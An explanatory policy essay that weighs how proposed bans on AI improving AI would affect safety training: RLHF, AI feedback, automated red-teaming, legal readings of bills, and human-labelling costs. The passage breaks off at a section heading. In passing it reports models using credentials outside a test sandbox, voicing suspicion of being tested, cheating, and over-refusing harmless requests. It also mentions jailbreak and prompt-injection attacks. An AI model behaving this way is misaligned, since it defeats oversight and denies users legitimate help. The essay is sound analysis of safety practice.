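# What it would cost in safety to limit frontier AI developers to human feedback and human red-teaming

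## How models are trained to be safe, and which steps AI now performs

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of it. Frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable models (OpenAI and Anthropic among them), turn this program into an assistant through several further rounds of training. Much of this later training is meant to make the model safe, so that it declines to help with a burglary, doesn't deceive its user, and doesn't delete a company's files because that is the quickest way to finish a task. Around 2022, people did most of the judging and testing that such training requires, but by 2026 AI models did a large part of it.

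The change matters because several people have proposed a ban on AI improving AI, which would forbid developers to use AI systems to develop, train or improve other AI systems or themselves. Such a ban is usually aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models helps to build a more capable one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included limits on recursive self-improvement, though not a ban, in his framework for legislation, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. But safety training also improves a model, so a broadly worded ban would cover it. The loss to developers would depend on which steps of that training AI performs today.

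### Pretraining and example answers

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the size of the collection as more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining gives a model knowledge and fluency but no particular standards of behavior, so a model with no further training may continue a recipe for a bomb as readily as a recipe for soup. Safety work at this stage consists of choosing which text to include.

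Around 2022, people had written nearly all of that text. Models now write some of it and help sort it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models among the training data. A system card is the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. OpenAI writes that for its GPT-5.6 models it uses safety classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to reduce harmful material. Human trainers and researchers still provide some of the data.

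The next step is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers so that it becomes more likely to give answers of that kind. In 2022, labellers (people whom a developer pays to judge, rank or write model answers) usually wrote these examples by hand. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues' *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced a method in which the model produces the examples itself. It drafts an answer, criticises the draft, rewrites it, and then trains on the rewritten version. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it teaches the model its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, through a large and varied set of examples. OpenAI does not say there whether people or models write those examples.

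### One harmful request under human feedback

Fine-tuning shows a model good answers but gives it little practice in telling better answers from worse ones. To teach that, developers use judgements of which of two answers is better, called preference comparisons.

In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. In one answer, the model recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. In the other, it replies that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy, advises against it and mentions the legal risk. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a labeller reads both answers and follows the developer's instructions to mark the less harmful one, which produces one preference comparison. Anthropic's crowdworkers made these comparisons in separate batches for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues report that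 RLHF typically used tens of thousands of them.

The comparisons then go into a reward model, a second model that learns from them to give any new answer a score. No labeller ever has to supply a number. In the common form of the method, the developer assumes that the difference between two scores fixes the chance that a labeller would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

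Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labellers' choices as well as possible. Suppose the refusal in the wifi example scores 1.5 and the hacking tip scores −0.5. The gap is 2, so the formula gives a probability of about 88% that a labeller prefers the refusal. With equal scores it would give 50%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

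Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts many requests, the reward model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the model can't learn from it until it has a score. Reward models exist because there are so many rollouts to score. A hypothetical run with 50,000 requests and 32 attempts at each would produce 1.6 million rollouts. A second run would produce another 1.6 million, because the model has changed and its old answers no longer represent it. The reward model uses what it learned from a limited set of human labels to score all of them, including answers to requests that no labeller saw, such as one about a neighbour's email account.

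This stretching also spreads mistakes in the human feedback. Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. This refusal of harmless requests, called over-refusal, is the usual side effect of crude safety training.

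Bai and colleagues point out that in RLHF the score already comes from a reward model, which is itself an AI model, rather than from a person watching the training. In the "human" method of 2022, people provided the initial feedback and the reward model did nearly all of the scoring. A ban that covered reward models would therefore also rule out human feedback as developers have practised it.

Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on the same ranked pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable, and the rejected one less probable, than before this training.

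### The same request under AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model compares the answers instead of a person. The model receives the wifi request and its two answers, along with a multiple-choice question asking which answer is better according to a given principle. It chooses one, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Developers train a reward model on many of these choices, then run reinforcement learning as they would with human feedback.

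Bai and colleagues put the drafting and rewriting stage before this one. After the model gave the tip about the app, they instructed it to identify what was harmful in its answer. It wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then instructed it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and used the resulting refusal as a training example. They repeated the cycle several times for each answer, choosing a principle at random each time.

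People still write the standard. In the 2022 experiment they wrote about ten principles, which Bai and colleagues admit to having chosen in a "fairly ad hoc" way. Crowdworkers had supplied harmful requests in earlier testing, and human labels still covered the whole of helpfulness. The model contributed the application of a written rule to one case after another, which is the part that consumes labour. (Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to the ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels.)

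The researchers had practical reasons for using AI feedback. A developer that changes its mind about what counts as harmful can edit a written principle and rerun the process, instead of collecting a new round of human labels. Ten principles are also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels, whose combined effect nobody can work out by reading them. Bai and colleagues concede, however, that giving AI more of the supervision could obscure how decisions are made. This worry has some merit, because a reader can examine a principle and still not know how the model applied it in a particular case.

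By 2026 the written standards had become substantial public documents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of models, says that its training of Mythos 5.1 after pretraining aimed to match the values in "Claude's constitution". OpenAI says that its models learn to follow policies and guidelines it has set.

It is harder to establish who now makes the comparisons. Anthropic states that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, so people are still involved. But the statement contains no figures, and people could be making half of the comparisons or one in a thousand. The wording also seems to be reused between releases, since it appears almost unchanged in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July. When the company released Mythos 5.2 that November, the commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos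 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the section on training.

OpenAI's account suggests, but does not confirm, that more of this work is now automated. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra attributes the model's better behaviour to changes in training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The system card adds that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions whenever they arise in other tasks, which requires a person or a model to detect them first. In 2022 a rollout was typically a written reply that a labeller could judge in about a minute, but an agent's rollout in 2026 may be a long series of commands, file edits and private reasoning, with the misconduct somewhere in the middle. People probably could not read these at the volume that reinforcement learning needs, so models probably do most of this grading.

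### Red-teaming, and retraining on what it finds

Reinforcement learning can correct only the faults that appear in the rollouts. Red-teamers look for the rest by deliberately trying to make the model behave harmfully, so that the developer can fix the faults they find. In 2022 the attacker was commonly a crowdworker who talked with the model and tried to bait it into a harmful reply. At Anthropic those conversations also supplied the pairs of answers for harmlessness labels, so attacking and labelling were almost a single job.

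In automated red-teaming, a model does some or all of the attacker's work, which includes choosing a harm to aim at, writing the attack, continuing the conversation and deciding whether the attack succeeded. OpenAI described using GPT-4T, a much older model, to think up goals such as getting advice on how to steal a car. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an attacking model, GPT-Red, into the training of its production models. It called the approach "a crucial form of self-improvement for safety", wording close to what a ban would use to describe the practice it prohibits.

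When red-teaming finds a fault in the model itself, developers generally collect the successful attacks, train the model to respond properly to them, and test it again. The new tests have to include the old attacks, to check that the repair has held, and ordinary requests, to check that the model has not begun to refuse them. With human attackers, this process takes as long as people need to invent and judge new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster version for the company's browser agent. An automated attacker uses reinforcement learning to look for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions in the web pages or documents that an agent reads, and OpenAI patches the weaknesses before criminals can use them.

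Attacker models produced both training data and test data for Astra. The risk is that the model learns to resist one attacker's habits but remains vulnerable to others. OpenAI therefore took half of the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) from an attacker that had contributed nothing to the training data. This is a sensible check, but the held-out attacker is also a model and may share blind spots with the others. OpenAI also tested Astra on difficult requests from human red-teamers and from real use.

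Developers have to repeat the loop for each new model because old fixes do not reliably carry over. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's next Astra release, GPT-6.2, initially resisted jailbreaks less well in some respects, and the company adjusted the boundary at which the model refuses high-risk requests.

### Tests before release

Before release, the developer tests the finished model, mostly to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. In 2022, Bai and colleagues compared their models by having crowdworkers converse with them and choose the better replies. They then converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

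The main tests of 2026 involve too many conversations for a human to take part in each one. OpenAI places its models in long exchanges with simulated users who press them on self-harm or emotional dependence, and checks every reply against its policies. It also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted the signs of misconduct. Anthropic runs an automated behavioural audit. For Mythos 5.2, it set up more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is meant to isolate a model from other systems, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These percentages should be treated with some caution, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in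 a test more often than other recent Claude models did.

Outside testing may also be automated. Three outside organisations examined Mythos 5.2 before release: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do; and Frontier Design. Gray Swan, which tested Astra for OpenAI with 1,810 selected attacks, also develops automated red-teaming tools. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house and devoted one section of the system card to Claude's own review of the alignment assessment. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, which discusses an earlier model's system card, thezvi had already named the growing automation of evaluation as a concern.

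People keep their largest role in testing what a model would enable a person to do. For the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons, Anthropic combines automated evaluations with red-teaming by outside experts and uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. These trials are slow and small. In the Mythos 5.2 exercises that thezvi quotes, each of two scenarios had 16 participants. Anthropic reserves the right to skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, reasoning that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

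## What a ban on AI improving AI would forbid, depending on its wording

A rule that AI must not improve AI could forbid most of modern safety training or almost none of it. That depends on how a regulator or court interprets "improve" and on whether the rule still applies when humans direct the work.

### Three readings

Under the narrow reading, the ban would cover only AI that does development work without human direction. It would forbid an AI agent from choosing its own experiments and training a successor, but it would allow a model to label answers in a process that engineers designed and supervise.

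The middle reading also forbids AI-written labels, critiques, training examples and attacks, but it allows reward models that learned from human labels. The strict reading forbids those reward models too, because no trained model may supply any part of the training signal, the information used to adjust the model during training. It would therefore also forbid the usual form of human feedback.

| Step | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Strict reading |
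|---|---|---|---|
| Preference comparisons written by AI | Legal | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Reward models trained on human labels | Legal | Legal | Forbidden |
| Training examples written by AI | Legal | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Automated attacks that enter training | Legal | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Automated attacks used only for testing | Legal | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI graders that score rollouts | Legal | Forbidden | Forbidden |
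| AI monitoring after release | Legal | Legal until its findings enter training | Legal until its findings enter training |

The middle and strict readings both need an exception for the model's own attempts. In human feedback, the model writes the two answers that the labeller compares, so a literal ban on AI-written training data would forbid human feedback too. The sensible interpretation lets a model produce attempts for people to judge, but doesn't let it judge them or write examples for another model to copy.

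The ban would allow a model to monitor live conversations and block a request for a nerve agent, because this doesn't change the released model. But if the developer trains on the blocked conversations, the monitor has helped to choose the training data. Classifiers that remove harmful text before pretraining also help to choose the training data. If a strict ban covered them, developers would have to sort trillions of words with hand-written rules and human readers, or leave more of the harmful text in.

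Under any of these readings, ordinary programs could still score a model's answers, because they aren't trained. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known solution, but it can't determine whether advice about a neighbour's wifi is harmful. A strict ban would therefore leave much of the training that makes models better at code and mathematics, but remove most of the automated training that makes them safe. Capability training on open-ended tasks would suffer too, but the imbalance is a serious problem for a law meant to improve safety.

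### What people could still do under the strict reading

Developers could still fine-tune a model on answers that people wrote, such as a good refusal of the wifi request. This is less useful for correcting the model's bad habits, because the labeller can write an answer without having to see how the model would have answered.

Direct preference optimisation on pairs that people ranked would also survive, and it does use the model's own mistakes. It keeps the reward model's formula for a labeller's choice, but takes the scores from the model in training:

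score = β × ln(p_now / p_before)

Here p_now is the probability the model currently assigns to the whole answer, p_before is the probability it assigned before this round of training, and β is a constant the developer chooses. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has so far doubled the probability of the refusal and halved that of the hacking tip. The scores are then about 0.07 and −0.07, which gives a probability of about 53% that a labeller prefers the refusal. Because the labeller did prefer it, training keeps widening the gap between the two scores.

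Developers calculate p_before with a frozen copy of the model they started from, so a very literal regulator might object that it comes from a trained model. The copy helps limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, but the labeller alone decides which answer is better. A more practical weakness is that, in its basic form, the method learns only from pairs that people have ranked. As the model changes, it makes new kinds of mistakes, and people have to rank new pairs to cover them.

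The remaining option is live scoring, in which a person scores each rollout as the model produces it. This is reinforcement learning in the full sense, with a person instead of a reward model. The earlier hypothetical run would require 1.6 million human judgements, one for each rollout, and training would have to wait for the scores.

### When a test becomes training

An automated attacker that only tests a model doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it doesn't improve the model in the ordinary sense of the word. But developers test models in order to fix them. If an AI attacker finds a fault and the developer repairs it, the model is better because of the attacker's work, and a regulator who looks at results could reasonably call that improvement.

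Suppose an attacking model discovers that the assistant gives the hacking tip to anyone who claims to be a network technician. The developer could respond in several ways:

- It could delay the release or put a filter in front of the model, without any further training.
- It could describe the weakness to its labellers, who would write their own stories about technicians and the right replies to them.
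- It could put the attacker's actual messages into the training data, with replies that people wrote.
- It could run the attacker inside reinforcement learning, so that the model learns from each new attack straight away.

The middle reading clearly forbids running the attacker inside training. It also forbids training on the attacker's messages, because AI wrote them, even though people wrote the replies. The labellers' stories are a harder case. People wrote them, but the idea came from a model, which an inspector could rarely prove.

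A workable rule would probably restrict AI-written text but not the ideas people take from it. Developers could not train on AI-written attacks, but their staff could act on whatever a test revealed. Developers would then keep most of their ability to find faults but repair them much more slowly. A stricter rule would bar the staff who test models from sharing findings with the staff who train them, which inspectors could check through access records. But a developer could then know about the technician trick and be unable to train the model against it, which seems perverse.

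Tests can also shape a model through selection. Developers save several versions of a model during training and choose one to release. If an AI attacker tests eight versions and the developer releases the most resistant, the attacker has affected the outcome without contributing any data. A single choice has little effect, because picking one of eight versions conveys at most 3 bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), the same as the maximum from three preference comparisons. However, a developer that made such a choice every hour, and restarted training from the chosen version each time, would slowly be training the model on the attacker's test results. A law that permits AI testing would have to either limit this practice or allow it.

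### From "No AIs improving AIs" to the UK bill

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks). Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, and one of the plan's safety conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". This condition would forbid AI from playing "a major role" in research or development that improves AI. Using a language model to train itself by optimising its parameters counts as a major role, but letting a coding assistant correct typos or write trivial functions doesn't.

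These examples don't settle whether the plan would allow AI feedback, so its treatment has to be inferred. The method in which a model criticises its own answers and trains on the rewritten versions looks close to the forbidden example. Preference comparisons are harder to classify. One comparison is about as trivial as a corrected typo, but fifty thousand of them can determine how a model responds to every harmful request, so a regulator would have to decide whether to count them singly or together. Critics of the plan argued that any line between major and minor help would be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful. For example, a short function that searches for better training settings is trivial to write but directly improves the model.

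ControlAI defended the policy by saying it applied only to "found systems", meaning AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation rather than write as code. It argued that this exempted most software and made the policy much less burdensome. A sceptical reader asked whether the definition would still cover nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, whose parameters come from gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce a model's errors.

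Both points have merit. The definition does exempt ordinary software, including a program that checks whether code runs. But it doesn't exempt the AI systems used in safety training, since the model that labels answers, the reward model and the automated attacker are all found systems. With its "major role" test, *A Narrow Path* seems to forbid at least what the middle reading forbids. The strict reading is also plausible, because a reward model plays such a large role in training.

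ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief that proposes a licensing regime, uses still broader wording, with no "major role" test. Its rule is that AI "should not improve or develop other AI systems", with particular emphasis on systems that people did not write directly. Read strictly, this forbids using a reward model to train an assistant, even if every label came from a person, because nobody directly writes the parameters of a neural network. On that reading, the rule would apply even to models below the brief's computing thresholds. A developer that broke it could lose its licences, have its systems deleted and face criminal prosecution.

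ControlAI probably didn't mean to outlaw human feedback. The brief doesn't mention human or AI feedback, and elsewhere it describes the capability to be prohibited as "autonomous self-improvement", which suggests the narrow reading. But ControlAI repeated the broad sentence in a British version of the brief. The same ambiguity appears in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a forum essay that favours a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, and especially on AIs used to improve themselves or "train other AIs". The reference to systems without a human in the loop fits the narrow reading, but "train other AIs" could also cover a reward model, which helps train another AI however closely people supervise it.

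ControlAI's later legislative draft, the *UK ASI Security Bill* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), is more carefully worded. It defines "automated AI research and development" as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research and development "to a substantial extent". The listed activities include generating training signals, modifying feedback or reward mechanisms, and training or testing AI systems. An AI-written preference comparison is plainly a training signal, so the bill comes much closer than the brief to naming AI feedback.

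The qualifications about autonomy and extent would probably still allow much AI feedback. A model that answers a multiple-choice question about two replies, within a process that engineers have fixed in advance, has less autonomy than an attacking model that picks its own targets and conducts its own conversations. Because the list includes testing, keeping the attacker's findings out of training would not be enough to avoid the definition. The bill therefore seems to fall between the narrow and middle readings for AI feedback, but it may go beyond the middle reading for automated red-teaming.

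Work that falls within the definition would not necessarily be illegal. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a law that would prohibit superintelligence but "monitor and restrict" its precursors. The bill is unlikely to pass. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law. Members often propose such bills to raise awareness of an issue (MLex, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government would not support the bill, although ministers left room for narrower measures on national security risks.

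### Self-improving models and waiting periods

US Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans in September 2026 to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act. It would outlaw models that "recursively self-improve" and models that, without a person's involvement, alter their goals or the controls for containing and stopping them. Developers could resume such work once federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved it. These details come from a summary Khanna gave CNBC. Stan (2026) noted in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* that her own outlet had not seen the bill.

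The reported summary doesn't mention AI feedback, so any reading of the bill on that point is an inference. The concern with models that act on their own suggests the narrow reading, as does the plan for the agency to license training and set standards for testing and human control. But "recursively self-improve" is ambiguous. If one Claude model labels answers for the next, and that model does the same for its successor, the process is recursive in the ordinary sense even when people supervise each round.

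A definition would not remove the difficulty unless someone could measure what it described. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another proposed framework, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement. That framework would leave a government body to develop them later with the companies it was measuring. Khanna's agency would probably face the same problem.

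Amodei's proposal avoids part of this problem by setting a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and asks for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". According to Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to improve the next generation. Human researchers would have that time to study the new model, and the responsible agency could extend the period.

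Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at developing future models, CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period over time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the company's choice of a shorter period than he recommends to pressure from investors and competitors.

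The trial exempts security and safety research, provided Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally, so AI feedback and automated red-teaming would largely continue. Even without the exemption, an older model could presumably keep labelling answers and writing attacks during the wait, because the rule as reported restricts only the newest one.

It is hard to decide what counts as safety work. The new model is helping with safety when it compares two replies to the wifi request, and improving capabilities when it compares two solutions to a programming problem. Developers can put both kinds of comparison into the same reward model and use it in a single training run. To apply the exemption strictly, a developer would need to separate the comparisons by purpose and record which model made each one. It is unclear from the published accounts of the trial whether Anthropic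 does this. The question may matter little with a two-week wait, but an agency that extended a 90-day wait several times would need an answer.

### Proposals that limit training itself

Some proposals would restrict frontier training regardless of whether people or models provide the feedback. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, has drafted an international agreement of this kind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations involved. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that they describe as near the frontier, used about four times the upper limit. A developer could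 not train another model on that scale even if people wrote every label. (The group accepts the loss of beneficial capabilities because it considers even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable.)

Below the limit, the draft's article on restricted research matters most. It covers improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would increase capabilities or make AI development more efficient. The article doesn't mention AI feedback or distinguish between human and AI researchers. A developer that applied an existing AI feedback method without improving it would probably not be doing restricted research. But a developer that found a way to get the same result from half as many human labels might be, since that makes development more efficient. The agreement could thus permit some AI feedback while obstructing research that would make human feedback affordable. A research controls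 division would classify restricted research as controlled or banned and could revise the categories, so the article's effect would depend heavily on the division's decisions.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have a similar effect on frontier developers but contains far less technical detail. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency is running and has established rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who tried to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison.

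Sanders and Casar don't define advanced AI development in the summary, and they mention neither fine-tuning nor AI feedback. If the term includes fine-tuning, as it would in ordinary usage, the pause would stop safety training whether humans or AI supplied the labels. Yet they also want the agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Removing a capability usually means training the model further, so the agency would have to permit some training and decide whether AI could supply the feedback.

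## How many human labels would be needed, and what they would cost in money and time

People would have to make every preference comparison under the middle reading, and score every rollout under the strict reading if the developer kept using reinforcement learning for open-ended behaviour. The same arithmetic covers both tasks:

hours = items × labellers per item × minutes per item ÷ 60

cost = hours × hourly pay × (1 + overhead)

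An item is one comparison or one rollout. Overhead is the cost of recruiting and managing labellers and checking their work, as a fraction of their pay.

### Two illustrations

A fixed set of 200,000 comparisons, with three labellers for each and three minutes per judgement, would take 30,000 hours of labelling. Before overhead, this would cost $0.6 million at $20 an hour, or $3 million at $100. The developer would pay for it only once, because a reward model would then do the scoring.

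Suppose the law forbids reward models, and people have to score 5 million rollouts while training runs, about three times the size of the earlier hypothetical run. With one labeller per rollout and three minutes per judgement, the work would take 250,000 hours. A full-time labeller works about 160 hours in four weeks, so the developer would need about 1,560 labellers to finish in four weeks. If each rollout is a long agent transcript that takes 30 minutes to read, the work would take 2.5 million hours and require more than 15,600 people.

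These numbers are illustrations and don't describe any developer's actual practice. Published figures can replace some of them.

### How many comparisons, and how many minutes each

Early preference sets had fewer than 200,000 comparisons. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using web searches, had 20,000, according to *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). Anthropic's public sets for helpfulness and harmlessness had about 46,000 and 45,000 usable pairs in *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023). For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over 1 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

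More recent work gives some reason to think that a few hundred thousand good comparisons are enough. For the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automated process curated tens of millions more. The human-verified pairs made up only a couple of percent of the final data but produced most of the improvement. This is encouraging for supporters of a ban, but the reward models still learned from the automatically curated pairs, and a good average result doesn't show that the human-verified pairs covered unusual kinds of harm.

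The time per judgement depends mostly on how much the labeller has to read. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judged 100 pairs of answers for harmlessness and took an average of 56 seconds per pair. Explaining their reasons afterwards brought the total to about six minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the requests were deliberately difficult and the answers long, a simple comparison took about seven minutes (419 seconds).

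Long recordings take even longer to check. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on long videos, used 87 hours of human work to check 152 pairs with three annotators each, or about 34 minutes of work per pair. An agent's transcript is probably more like a long video than a chat reply, because a labeller who skips the middle might miss the misconduct.

Labelling time and cost rise in proportion to the number of people who judge each item. For *HPSv3* (2025), a set of image comparisons, 9 to 19 people judged each pair in the main collection, and the researchers trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence between annotators. The first illustration would take 90,000 hours with nine labellers per item instead of three.

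Developers can also get more training data from each judgement. In the study of text spans, annotators marked the passages they liked and disliked, which took only 9% longer than a plain comparison. The researchers then produced about ten training pairs from each original pair, which made each training pair more than nine times faster to produce. But the additional pairs were synthetic and relied on calls to a language model, so developers probably couldn't use this method under the middle reading.

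### Pay and prices

Hourly pay ranges from about $8 to $250. The annotators in *PlaylistEval* earned $8.23 on average. Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies contractors to AI developers, pays specialists far more. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports rates of up to $45 for a video editor, $150 for a poet and $250 for a dermatologist. Sacra, an investment-research firm, puts average pay at Mercor above $85.

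The developer pays more than the labeller receives. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*). That makes the overhead in the formula about 50%, so an hour of work at $85 costs the developer about $128. The developer must also pay its own staff to write the instructions and review samples.

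The table reworks the two illustrations at this price. The 30-minute figure is still an assumption.

| Task | Time per judgement | Hours | Full-time people for four weeks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, short answers | 56 seconds | 9,300 | 58 | $1.2 million |
| Fixed set, long answers | 7 minutes | 70,000 | 440 | $8.9 million |
| Fixed set, agent transcripts | 30 minutes | 300,000 | 1,900 | $38 million |
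| Live scoring, short answers | 56 seconds | 78,000 | 490 | $9.9 million |
| Live scoring, long answers | 7 minutes | 583,000 | 3,600 | $74 million |
| Live scoring, agent transcripts | 30 minutes | 2.5 million | 15,600 | $319 million |

Live scoring of chat answers might be somewhat faster than this, since the labeller reads one answer instead of two. The fixed set could also be much cheaper. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a pair cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 to label. At that rate, 600,000 judgements would cost $60,000 to $420,000.

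A ban would probably increase the cost of checking. Ordinary quality control includes tests like the one in *HPSv3*, which required annotators to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs correctly. Under the middle reading, the developer would also have to show that a person had made each judgement. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the software had detected some of them using AI to critique the AI. This currently breaches the contractor's terms, but under a ban it could make the developer's training data illegal.

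The companies that sell human data also use a lot of AI. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Micro1, a smaller competitor, is moving towards synthetic data such as automatic video descriptions, according to Inc. Russia. A regulator would have to decide which of these uses put AI judgements into the training data.

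### Whether a large developer could afford it

OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). The fixed set of long answers would cost less than 0.05% of that, and a hundred such sets would cost less than 5%. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The fixed set of agent transcripts would add about 0.6% to that spending.

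Developers already buy human data on a far larger scale than this. There are no good statistics, but investors and industry insiders put the spending at over $10 billion in 2025, mostly by about five companies, according to *Feeding the machine*. The sellers' revenues make a figure of that order believable:

- Surge AI took in over $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI $870 million, Vinn and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion, though this figure is less certain. Some of Scale's customers reportedly left after Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).
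- Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, of which 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend. The figures come from documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year.
- Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, had reached nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, The Information reported, up from between $5 million and $10 million a year earlier.

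Some of this money pays for training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, rather than for judgements about answers. Mercor, Surge and Handshake now also build these environments, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Much of the rest goes on making models more capable. CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* describes how developers hire Mercor to improve a model in a field such as finance or architecture.

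PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* relayed an older, lower forecast, in which OpenAI's training data costs fell from $500 million a year to $200 million. But the same forecast put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $4 billion, and the company took in about $13 billion, so it is a poor guide to current spending.

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by ddkang, raises a more serious objection to the claim that money is a small obstacle. It estimates that good human data for later training already costs more than the marginal computing used with it, meaning the additional computing for the training itself. This is compatible with the percentages above, because a developer's whole research budget also pays for experiments and internal use. Human data can therefore cost more than computing in a training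 run and still be a small part of what the company spends.

The cost would also rise if people had to replace AI labels one for one. Suppose a developer now uses 20 million AI-labelled pairs of long answers. Having one person spend seven minutes judging each pair would take 2.3 million hours and cost about $300 million. OpenAI could pay that, but a start-up or a university laboratory could not. Labelling prices would probably rise, because the middle reading also forbids AI labels for capability training, so capability teams would be trying to hire many of the same people.

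Under the middle reading, money would be a modest obstacle for the largest developers. Time could still be a problem, because 2.3 million hours is nearly as much work as the largest live-scoring case in the table requires.

### Why training would have to wait for people

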